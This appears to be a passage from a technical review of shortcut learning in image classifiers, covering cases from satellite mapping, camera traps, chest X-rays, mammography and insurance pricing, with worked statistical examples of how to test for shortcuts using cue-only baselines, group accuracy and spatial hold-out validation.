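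The researchers had mislabelled one of the two missed images. It contained no power lines, and the network correctly classified it as "no utility". But the network classified the mirror image of the same scene as overgrown equipment, which suggests that it can assign that label without detecting a wire.

Park and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the score, to check what the networks relied on. Some power lines stood out on the VGG11 maps, and the researchers take this as proof that the network was learning to recognise power lines. But the edge of the street and a boundary between dark and light road surface stood out too. The ResNet-18 maps highlighted the whole area of trees and wires.

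These maps make it likely that the wires had some influence, but they don't show whether the networks needed the wires. Painting out the wires in the overgrown images, or testing on streets and sources outside the training set, would have answered that question more directly, but the study reports neither test.

### Poverty maps and the urban-rural divide

Governments and aid agencies use satellite images to estimate which regions are poor when they lack recent surveys. Cities are richer than the countryside on average and look very different from above, so a model could produce a fairly accurate national poverty map by recognising cities. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) looked for signs of this shortcut in ten countries. Their encoder used fixed random filters to turn each image into 4,000 numbers, and their head was a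 weighted sum of those numbers, fitted with a penalty on large weights.

Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of regions, from poorest to richest, matched the order in survey data, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship. Across whole countries, the average correlation was between 0.71 and 0.83. It was 0.51–0.74 among urban regions and 0.40–0.82 among rural regions. Every country had a substantially lower correlation in at least one of these two groups than nationally. In a simulated aid programme for the poorest fifth of regions, the maps correctly identified 54–71% of the eligible regions nationally, but only 46–65% when the programme covered cities alone.

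The models must have used more than whether a place was in a city, because that alone could not rank places within cities. They could still have relied heavily on how built-up each place was. Aiken and colleagues raise this as a possibility, and the close link between wealth and urbanisation in most of the countries supports it.

A lower correlation within cities doesn't prove it. Wealth varies less among urban regions than across a whole country, so the same errors disturb the ranking more. Suppose a model's predictions equal true wealth plus random error, with a national correlation of 0.80. If the spread of wealth within cities is 70% of the national spread and the errors stay the same size, the correlation within cities falls to

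$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.5625}} \approx 0.68,$$

where 0.5625 is the variance of the error when the national variance of wealth is 1. This model has no urban-rural shortcut.

The United States and the Philippines provide better evidence. Random errors pull predictions towards the middle, so poor rural areas look richer than they are and receive too little aid. To measure this effect, Aiken and colleagues added random noise to the true wealth figures and used them to allocate aid. In most countries, allocations based on the satellite maps erred in the same direction as those based on the noisy figures. In these two, rural areas received too little aid under the noisy figures, but their share was 2–3 percentage points too high under the maps. A model that treats built-up land as a sign of wealth would produce this error by missing poor city districts. The link between wealth and urbanisation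 is also relatively weak in both countries, so such a rule should fail there.

Correcting the average prediction separately for urban and rural regions often brought the allocation closer to the one based on surveys. This correction required reliable data on which regions were urban, and it could make the allocation worse in the two countries where the maps already missed the urban poor.

Later work has not settled the cause. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), which combines satellite images with mobile phone data, reports a rank correlation of 0.756 in rural areas and 0.516 in urban ones. The paper does not determine the reason for this gap, because all 1,925 areas below its poverty threshold were rural and urban areas differed less in wealth. In *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery*, Park, Lee and colleagues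 (2025) addressed a related cue, bright night lights from places where nobody lives. They adjusted for it during training and added other signs of deprivation. Their model outperformed earlier ones in Cape Town, Dhaka and Phnom Penh, though better accuracy doesn't by itself show that the earlier models relied on the lights.

### Animals at new camera sites

An influential early example comes from ground-level camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. Each camera stays in place, so its pictures all have nearly the same background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) fine-tuned a pretrained network on 13,553 images from ten sites in the American Southwest. The network misidentified 19% of the animals in new pictures from those sites and 41% in pictures from nine other sites in the same region. The mix of species was similar,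 so it probably did not account for the difference.

The background is an obvious possible cause, since a network could learn that a certain rock means "bobcat". When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals, the error rates more than halved, to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, but the ratio between them grew slightly. The network did not transfer well to new places. The experiment does not identify the cue responsible, because a crop still contains some background, and sites also differ in lighting, camera type and the angle at which animals appear.

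The number of pictures per site made little difference. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available images and 83.4% with all of them. Adding pictures from the same sites is like photographing more houses in the same neighbourhoods. Increasing the number of sites from two to ten did not help much either, although the researchers expected that many more than ten would.

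A model can also fail in a new region because it meets species that were not in its training data, which is not a shortcut problem. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute the drop in accuracy partly to such species and partly to changed backgrounds. More recently, *WildIng* (2026) uses the Terra Incognita images, along with others from the Serengeti, to develop models that cope better with a change of region.

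### Texture in land-cover maps

Land-cover models assign each pixel of an aerial image a class, such as tree, water, road or building. *Impacts of Color and Texture Distortions on Earth Observation Data* (Willbo, Pirinen and colleagues, 2024) examined which visual properties mattered to three such models trained on OpenEarthMap, a collection of 5,000 images from 44 countries.

The researchers altered one type of land at a time in the test images. To remove colour from trees, for example, they turned all the tree pixels grey. To remove texture, they shuffled the tree pixels among themselves, which keeps the same colours but destroys the pattern of crowns and shadows. Removing colour usually did little harm. Shuffling lowered accuracy much faster, and even shuffling 10–30% of the pixels, a change people can hardly see, made the models worse on several types of land.

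The networks in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments preferred colour, so a preference found with simple shapes may not carry over to aerial images.

Willbo and colleagues also found that the models depended strongly on a patch's surroundings. In a shuffled patch of bare ground, the models misclassified the interior but still recognised the border, where other types of land were close by. When the researchers also replaced everything outside the patch with a uniform colour, the models misclassified the border too. Replacing the surroundings lowered accuracy even for patches with no shuffled pixels.

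These experiments show that the models are sensitive to texture and context, but they do not establish that the models rely on shortcuts. Texture is a sensible way to tell trees from grass, and a specialist would use it too. Shuffling also produces images unlike any in the training data, so a model with a reasonable rule could fail on them. A test for a shortcut would need real places where the texture or surroundings suggest the wrong answer, such as a roof planted with shrubs.

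## Shortcuts found in models that score risk to people and property

Most of the public evidence on shortcuts in risk scores comes from medicine. Hospitals have released large X-ray datasets, so researchers can retrain a published model, test it on patients from another hospital and ask a radiologist to review its mistakes. Insurers usually keep their photographs and claims private. Medical models output a probability of disease instead of a grade for a house, but developers train both kinds of model on labelled images in the same way.

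### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and many were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled its X-rays also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility.

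The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

A cue-only baseline, a simple model that uses only the suspected cue, scored 0.861 on the combined test set by ranking the X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It could use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but on average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

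Within a single hospital this cue is constant, so it can't help rank patients there. The combined model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of models trained at each hospital alone. It also did no worse than those two models in Indiana. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is therefore probably due more to the inflated first figure than to harm to the model.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the link between hospital and pneumonia. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is far too large to be chance. The fall is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases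 of pneumonia.

The problem can remain even when all the images come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency X-rays were stored with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A developer who buys aerial photographs of one county from two survey companies could have the same problem.

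### COVID-19 models that used text markers and shoulders

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so several research groups took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a training set of this kind, with 408 positive X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH.

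The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost as much. Training on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region, did not close the gap either.

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted the shoulders and the markers that label a patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, enough to turn a probability of 95% into 6%, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57. Swapping or inserting random patches of the same size almost never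 had so large an effect. These figures come from individual examples, so they show how much a marker could change the model's output but not how often one determined the prediction.

Removing the obvious cues may not stop a model from using shortcuts. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks still used differences between image sources after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs and removed large differences in patients' ages. One possible cause is an X-ray machine used only on a COVID-19 ward, which could leave its own trace in every image.

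Testing a model at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, which also shared the difference in shoulder position. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. That goes a little beyond their measurements, which show how much performance was lost at the new hospitals but not how much of the rest depended on shortcuts that still worked there.

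DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### Chest drains and marks on the skin

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

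Chest drains, a treatment for pneumothorax, were present in 80% of the positive cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless.

Doctors insert the drain because of the diagnosis. A photograph of a house can contain the same kind of cue if it was taken after the event that the label records. In such a set, a blue tarpaulin on the roof would predict storm damage very well but be useless for choosing which roofs to inspect before a storm.

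The untreated cases may have been harder to see, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network relied on drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence. Its model gave pneumothorax a higher score when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Earlier studies had reported that such models performed differently for men and women. In one collection, this difference was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains but not after the researchers balanced the drains. This suggests that drains caused much of the difference, though a non-significant result can't show that it disappeared.

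A model can also do badly on a group of patients without any shortcut if their condition is hard to see. In another of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' datasets, a network found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

There is similar evidence for skin cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites earlier work in which a network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them had ink markings, and raised significantly more false alarms as a result. Surgeons mark lesions they intend to remove, which would make ink a sign of suspicion in any collection of clinical photographs. The melanoma study kept marked images in its own data. All of its lesions were melanomas that needed removal, so a model could not use ink to tell harmless lesions from dangerous ones, though doctors might still have outlined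 the thicker melanomas more often.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text can have average accuracy that hides a collapse on particular diagnoses. It compares demographic groups on the same mix of findings and labels, because otherwise a gap between groups may come from differences in their illnesses.

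*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospitals can't check for a cue they never recorded, such as a subtle difference in how a machine forms its images. The usual alternative is to group images by the network's own features and look for groups with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had some success with this. Their grouping didn't use drain labels, but drains appeared in 84% of the pneumothorax cases in a low-error group and 17% of those in a high-error group. According to the 2026 paper, this method is unlikely to find faint image differences, because training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variation. However, the experiments with JPEG settings described earlier suggest that traces of the camera often remain in the features.

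### Mammograms and the AUC paradox

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a cancer model on breast X-rays from an American hospital and a British collection. One of the four possible cues they checked was the small text label, burned into some images, marking which breast is shown and from what angle. A model given only these labels, with all breast tissue removed, reached an AUC of 0.691 on the American images. Images without a label were about twice as likely to show cancer.

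The source of the image was a stronger cue. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the American screening exams in the test set and 31.4% of the British ones, because the British collection deliberately included extra cancers. The model's AUC was 0.838 on the American exams, 0.892 on the British ones and 0.945 on the two combined. Tsue and colleagues call this the AUC paradox, because the combined score would be expected to fall between the other two.

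In an invented example, Clinic A has 10 patients with cancer and 90 without, while Clinic B has 90 with cancer and 10 without. Within each clinic, the model gives the patient with cancer the higher score in 70% of pairs, so the AUC is 0.70 in both. The model has also learned to recognise Clinic B and scores every patient there above every patient at Clinic A.

| Patient with cancer / patient without | Number of pairs | Pairs in the right order |
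|---|---|---|
| Clinic A / Clinic A | 10 × 90 = 900 | 630 |
| Clinic B / Clinic B | 90 × 10 = 900 | 630 |
| Clinic B / Clinic A | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Clinic A / Clinic B | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 9,360 |

The combined AUC is 0.936. Most pairs consist of a cancer patient from Clinic B and a healthy patient from Clinic A, and the model ranks all of these correctly just by recognising the clinic. Recognising the clinic gives the wrong answer in only 1% of pairs.

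For any number of groups, the combined AUC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, n_j\, \text{AUC}_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all cancers found in group $i$, $n_j$ is the share of all healthy patients in group $j$, and $\text{AUC}_{ij}$ compares the cancers of one with the healthy patients of the other. In the mammography test set, 77% of the pairs set a British cancer against a healthy American exam. Tsue and colleagues report that AUC was 0.367 higher on these pairs than on the opposite ones, American cancers against healthy British exams. Together with the other published figures, this implies about 0.98 for the first kind and 0.61 for the second.

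The researchers reduced the problem by drawing cancer exams and healthy exams equally from both countries during training. They then dropped the diagnostic exams, which follow up a suspected problem and show cancer far more often than routine screening.

| Training data | AUC, both countries together | AUC, American | AUC, British |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Balanced between countries | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
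| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

Across the three models, the AUC within each country rose as the combined AUC fell. A developer who chose the model with the highest combined AUC would have picked the worst one for patients in either country.

The paradox also appeared when the researchers combined screening and diagnostic exams from the American hospital (AUC 0.903 together, 0.861 and 0.862 apart). It did not appear when they combined exams from two scanner models. Yet cancer was more common on exams from the newer scanner, a network could identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.978, and the cancer model tended to give the newer scanner's images higher scores. A combined AUC that lies between those of its parts therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the equipment. The American scanner comparison is also weak because the test set included only 14 cancers from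 the older scanner.

An insurer could get the same inflated AUC by testing a wildfire model on pooled houses from a forested canyon, where most are high-risk, and a suburb, where few are. Reporting a separate AUC for each area would avoid this.

### Car accidents and the look of a house

People broadly agree that a text marker in an image should not affect a medical diagnosis. It is less clear which features an insurance model should ignore, because insurers have always priced policies on factors that correlate with claims but may not cause them.

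Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński (2019), in *Google Street View image of a house predicts car accident risk*, took 20,000 motor policies from a Polish insurer and looked up the policyholders' homes in Google's street and satellite images. People, rather than a neural network, recorded each house's type, age and condition, the kind of neighbourhood, its building density, the residents' apparent wealth and the quality of the street image. The researchers then tested whether these features helped to predict claims for damage to other people's property, after allowing for the insurer's own prediction, which already used the driver, the car, past claims and the postcode area.

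Five of the seven features were statistically significant. They raised the average Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks policies by number of claims, from 38.2% to 40.1%. All the insurer's own variables had together raised it by about 8 points.

The study gives some evidence that the new features help, but it is not strong. Claims are rare, at about 5% a year, and the Gini coefficient of a model with no customer information at all ranged from 20% to 38% depending on which policies were in the test sample. The new features helped in 18 of 20 test samples, but all 20 were drawn from the same 20,000 policies. The researchers also reduced each significant feature to two categories. If they chose the categories after seeing the claims, the features would look somewhat more useful than they are.

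One of the five significant features was the quality of the Street View picture. A blurred or missing photograph can't affect how someone drives. Poor image quality may be more common on remote roads or in gated estates, but the study doesn't establish why the feature was significant. An image model trained on the same claims could learn the same signal even if nobody had specified it as a feature.

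### Street photographs in home insurance

Blier-Wong, Lamontagne and Marceau (2023) used an image model in *A representation-learning approach for insurance pricing with images*. They had about 420,000 home insurance records from Québec City, covering some 40,000 households, and a Street View picture of each home. For any given type of damage, more than 99% of the records had no claim, so a network trained directly on claims would probably have overfitted.

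They therefore used pretrained encoders and, in some versions, adapted them to predict entries in the city's property-tax records, such as a building's year of construction, number of storeys and value. The encoder turned each picture into 8, 16 or 32 numbers. A standard pricing formula combined these with the client's age, the age of the roof and building, and the amount of cover. The claims influenced the weight that the formula gave to each number but not the encoder itself.

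All 36 versions predicted how often sewer backups and other water damage would occur slightly better than the same formula without pictures. The best version reduced the error measure by 1.3% for sewer backups and 0.4% for water damage. The pictures didn't consistently improve predictions for fire or theft, usually made predictions for hail worse, and added little to predictions of how much a claim would cost.

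A picture of the front of a house may help to predict a blocked sewer because it reveals the house's age. Once the formula included the numbers derived from the image, the recorded age no longer helped to predict water damage, though it still helped with sewer backups. The picture may also reveal the neighbourhood, and neighbours share a sewer. A model that has learned which streets have old pipes would work in Québec City but could fail in the next town, where similar houses have newer pipes. Testing the model on whole neighbourhoods, or another city, left out of training would help to separate these explanations. Blier-Wong and colleagues say that their method can't establish a causal link, though they think one probably exists, and they recommend finding out which parts of the image matter.

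### Shortcut, fair predictor or stand-in

Repainting a shabby house doesn't change how its owner drives, so the look of the house doesn't cause accidents, but that doesn't make it a shortcut in every sense. An insurer can use it to predict claims among its own customers if the link between the look of a house and its owner's claims holds year after year. It becomes a shortcut once that link breaks, for instance when the insurer starts selling in a region where careful drivers live in old blocks of flats. The Polish study did not test whether the link breaks under such a change.

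A cue can also be objectionable even if it is reliable everywhere. Kita-Wojciechowska and Kidziński warn that features of a house may stand in for ethnicity, religion or social status, which some jurisdictions forbid insurers to use in setting prices. They measured none of these. Guesses at residents' wealth were not a significant predictor, but this is weak reassurance because the people guessing often disagreed with each other, and the type and condition of a house probably carry much of the same information. In the Québec study, some of the numbers derived from the images came from a network trained to estimate the house's value, so they describe wealth almost by design.

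Most tests for shortcuts can't show whether a score charges people for their income or ethnicity. They look for a drop in performance on data where the cue no longer predicts the label, but a stand-in for income may predict claims equally well in every city, like the COVID-19 cues that also worked at the new hospital. Detecting the problem requires data on income or ethnicity, which an insurer may not hold.

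Blier-Wong and colleagues set out criteria for images used in pricing, drawing on the US Actuarial Standards Board's standards. In their view, an image should show things that could cause or suffer a loss, and should not reveal a customer's race or gender. They propose using software to black out passers-by and temporary objects such as waste bins. They also warn that cameras may be better in richer neighbourhoods, which would make picture quality a clue to income. Images that meet all these criteria can still contain spurious correlations.

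The form in which image information enters the price also matters. Blier-Wong's September 2026 review, *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, distinguishes named variables, such as the roof material visible in a picture, from the unnamed numbers that an encoder produces. A homeowner can dispute a record of a wooden roof by sending a photograph of the tiles, but can't dispute the seventeenth of 32 numbers this way, because it may not correspond to anything a person could name. Blier-Wong recommends that insurers keep the source image, the model version and the validation results so that they can trace why an estimate changed.

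Outsiders have little data with which to check these models. The Polish claims data are private, and the insurer built its own model from a larger dataset that it did not disclose. The Québec researchers could publish only relative figures for the frequency and cost of each kind of claim. Both studies used mainly street-level pictures, and neither tested an image-based score that an insurer was already using to set prices or refuse cover. To check whether a commercial wildfire score depends on the nearest branch, a researcher would need the scores of many houses, the aerial photographs used to produce them and the claims that followed. Insurers and their suppliers usually hold all three.

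## Tests that use chosen groups and places

A developer who has a model's scores, the photographs and the expert's grades can look for a shortcut without altering the model or any image. The developer chooses which houses the model scores and compares its results between groups of houses or between places.

### Predicting scores from tree distance alone

A cue-only baseline for a wildfire model uses one number per house, the distance to the nearest branch. The developer fits it to the expert's grades. If distance predicts the grades poorly and the model predicts them well, the model must be using something besides distance. If distance does about as well as the model, the model's accuracy is not evidence that it uses the roof or deck. The chest X-ray study that ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate used this kind of baseline.

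Next, the developer uses distance to predict the model's own scores. When an expert weighs many things, the grades correlate only weakly with the branches. A model whose scores correlate strongly with them is therefore probably relying on branches too much.

The last step is to compare houses at the same tree distance. If the model's scores still rise and fall with the expert's grades among those houses, the model has some information beyond the distance. Partial correlation measures this for all the houses at once. With $s$ for the model's score, $y$ for the expert's grade and $c$ for the closeness of the nearest branch, it is

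$$r_{sy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sc}\,r_{cy}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{cy}^2)}}.$$

This is the correlation between the parts of the score and the grade that a straight-line prediction from closeness leaves unexplained. Here are two invented models, tested on the same 300 houses:

| Correlation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness and expert's grade | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model's score and expert's grade | 0.68 | 0.80 |
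| Model's score and closeness | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Model's score and expert's grade, at equal closeness | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Model A does slightly worse than tree distance alone, and its scores are nearly determined by that distance. Its partial correlation of 0.07 could be due to chance, because the margin of error with 300 independent houses is about 0.11 either way. Model B's scores are no more closely related to branch distance than the expert's grades are, and they still agree fairly well with those grades among houses whose branches are equally close.

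A regression of the score on both closeness and grade gives similar information. With all three variables rescaled to the same spread, the weights on closeness and grade are 0.93 and 0.03 for Model A, and 0.27 and 0.61 for Model B. Model B's weight on closeness isn't necessarily a fault, because even the best fit gives the trees some weight when the model reads decks imperfectly.

A high partial correlation can also be misleading. Suppose a model scores houses only by how close the nearest branch is, and the developer controls for tree distance using a coarse map whose distances have a correlation of 0.9 with the true ones. Houses with equal distances on the map then have different true distances, which the model can detect in the photographs. If true closeness has a correlation of 0.70 with the grade, the model still gets a partial correlation of 0.39. The developer therefore needs to measure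 the cue about as precisely as the model can.

The straight line can cause a similar error if risk jumps at some distance, such as 35 feet. Comparing houses within narrow bands of distance avoids this. Even a sound result rules out only the cue that the developer measured, so Model B's 0.61 could still come from relying on solar panels.

### Counting the conflicting cases

A two-by-two table shows more directly where a model fails. The developer sorts the test houses by whether a branch is near and whether the expert graded them high or low risk, then calculates the accuracy in each of the four groups. The lowest of the four is called the worst-group accuracy. The building-damage study used much the same method, with neighbouring buildings in place of branches.

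Take another invented model and the same mix of houses as before, with 6% conflicting cases:

| | Expert: high risk | Expert: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Branch within 35 feet | 140 of 141 right | 7 of 12 right |
| No branch within 35 feet | 2 of 6 right | 138 of 141 right |

The model is right on 287 of the 300 houses, or 96%. It is least accurate on dangerous houses without a nearby branch, which are also the ones an insurer would most regret calling safe. It is right on two of these six houses, or 33%, but with so few houses, its true accuracy on this group could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

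To estimate an accuracy $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent cases. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so a margin of 10 percentage points takes at most about 96 conflicting cases. If 6% of houses conflict, the expert would have to grade about 1,600 random photographs to find them.

That covers the two conflicting groups combined. Dangerous houses without a nearby branch make up only 2% of the total, so finding 96 of them would take 4,800 random photographs, more than many projects have labelled.

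A test can detect a crude shortcut with far fewer conflicting cases. If a model gets all of 18 such cases wrong, its true accuracy on houses of this kind is almost certainly below 20%. The larger numbers are necessary for models that follow the cue only some of the time.

Deliberately looking for conflicting cases is therefore better. A canopy map can identify houses without a nearby branch, but grading only those would still take 2,400 photographs instead of 4,800. Building permits that mention wood-shake roofs or attached decks would narrow the search further. If 30% of the selected houses were dangerous, 320 photographs would supply the 96 cases.

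Records that don't depend on the photograph are a safer way to find test houses, because houses picked for an obvious deck in the photograph may be easier for the model than other dangerous houses. The developer also shouldn't choose houses based on the model's errors. Conflicting cases make up a larger share of the enriched set than of real houses, so an estimate of overall accuracy has to weight each group by its real share.

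Small groups also tend to make worst-group accuracy look lower than it is. Suppose a model is truly 90% accurate in all four groups, and each group contains 25 test houses. The lowest of the four results will be about 84% on average, by chance. Developers who compare models on this measure need to report the group sizes.

For a model that gives a numerical score, the equivalent check takes houses that the expert graded the same and compares the average score of those with a nearby branch to the average score of those without one. Checking only whether the model scores low-risk houses too high would be misleading, because almost any imperfect model pulls its predictions towards the middle.

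### Holding out whole places

Unlike the baseline and the table, holding out places does not require anyone to name the cue. The developer trains the model on some neighbourhoods and tests it on others, so a cue that predicts the label only in the training neighbourhoods no longer helps the model.

A study of forests in central Africa shows how much this can change a result. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used inventories of 11.8 million trees to calculate the weight of living wood per hectare. They trained a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to predict that weight for squares one kilometre wide. Its inputs were nine satellite measurements and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

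When the researchers held out a random tenth of the squares at a time, the model's $R^2$ (the squared correlation between predicted and measured values) was 0.53. They then grouped the squares into 44 clusters up to 150 kilometres across and held out one cluster at a time. The $R^2$ fell to 0.14, and the typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, not much better than the 82 tonnes from predicting the average everywhere.

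They also tested the model on single squares after removing all training squares within a chosen distance. The $R^2$ was about 0.50 with no gap, 0.15 with a gap of 50 kilometres, and almost zero with gaps of more than 100 kilometres. Measured biomass was similar over distances of up to about 120 kilometres, so the model's accuracy disappeared at roughly the distance where nearby forest stopped helping to predict a square's biomass.

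Ploton and colleagues explained this result with a cue-only baseline, a second model trained only on each square's coordinates. It performed about as well as the full model at every distance. They could also predict a square's location to within about 25 kilometres from the satellite and climate inputs. The full model had probably learned to identify a square's location and predict its biomass from that of nearby forest. *Limitations of machine learning in a spatial context* describes the general danger that, when the inputs reveal location, a flexible model can reproduce any spatial pattern in its training data, including one unrelated to those inputs.

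An ordinary check for leftover spatial patterns in the model's errors found nothing wrong, because the model had absorbed those patterns into its predictions.

The forest model used tables of numbers, but Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022) tested an image network in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*. They used drone photographs of 47 sites in Germany's Black Forest, each 100 metres square. They cut each site into about 1,500 tiles, 2.56 metres wide, and trained the network to identify the tree species in each pixel. They scored the same trained network twice, once on random tiles from the training sites and once on seven sites not used in training.

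Testing on the random tiles overstated the F1 score by 14.6% when the network had trained on 40 sites, 17.7% with 25 and 27.9% with 10. Even 10 sites supplied about 15,000 tiles, so the small number of sites mattered despite the many tiles. Flipping the training tiles or varying their brightness and contrast did not reduce the overstatement.

Kattenborn and colleagues remark that one might expect a network to learn branching patterns, which should look the same in the next valley. The gap between the random test and the new sites doesn't prove that it learned something else. Tiles a few metres apart can show the same tree, so the random test partly measured how well the network recognised crowns it had seen in training. The new sites may also have been harder. To tell whether the gap comes from a shortcut or from real differences at the new sites, a developer can run the cue-only baseline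 on the same splits, as the forest study did.

The right groups to hold out depend on what will change when the model is in use. An insurer that will score houses in the next fire season should hold out whole fires, and one that is about to change survey companies should hold out all the images from some cameras. Holding out random neighbourhoods would test neither change if every fire and every camera still appeared in the training set.

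The number of held-out places limits the precision of the estimate. If a model scores 60%, 70%, 85%, 90% and 95% in five held-out neighbourhoods, the average is 80%, but as an estimate for neighbourhoods in general it is uncertain by about 18 points either way. Separate results for each place are more informative than one pooled figure. A pooled AUC can even be higher than the AUC for any single place.

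### Leakage between neighbouring pixels

Some splits fail in a simpler way, because the same pixels appear in both the training and test images. Researchers have studied this closely in hyperspectral images, which record a hundred or more narrow bands of light per pixel. A model typically receives a small patch and predicts what covers the ground at its centre, and the whole labelled set often comes from one image. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), a random split of one such image left 47.69% of the test pixels directly beside a training pixel.

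*Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification* (Alkhatib, 2026) trained six models on an image of Pavia University in Italy, with 94 labelled pixels for each of nine types of surface. It compared a random split with one that kept the training and test areas further apart. *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)* (Dabo, Linardi and Paris, 2026) made the same comparison with five models on three images, and also removed the border zone where patches could overlap.

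| Study | Image and model | Random split | Spatial split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkhatib | Pavia, 3D convolutional network | 96.2% | 55.2% |
| Alkhatib | Pavia, vision transformer | 91.8% | 51.1% |
| Alkhatib | Pavia, support vector machine | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| Dabo and colleagues | Indian Pines, SpectralFormer | 96% | 39% |
| Dabo and colleagues | Salinas, SpectralFormer | 99% | 83% |

The support vector machine, an older method that depends mainly on a pixel's colours, scored almost 30 points below the transformer under the random split and about the same under the spatial one. The transformer led under the random split because it had already been trained on the surroundings of the test pixels.

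Leakage explains only part of the drop. A random split scatters the 94 training pixels across the image, while a spatial split probably takes them from a smaller, less varied area, which makes the task harder. The results also vary a lot between runs, with a spread of about nine points for the convolutional network under the spatial split.

Larger patches increase the overlap between training and test data. In Alkhatib's random split, the share of test-patch pixels that also lay in training patches of the same class rose from 23% with patches 5 pixels wide to 77% with patches 19 pixels wide. Dividing an image into separate training and test zones doesn't fully remove the overlap, because patches near a boundary extend across it. *A PyTorch Library for Hyperspectral Image Models* (2026) reports that, in 24 images divided this way, between 6.7% and 81.6% of the validation and test patches still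 shared pixels with a training patch.

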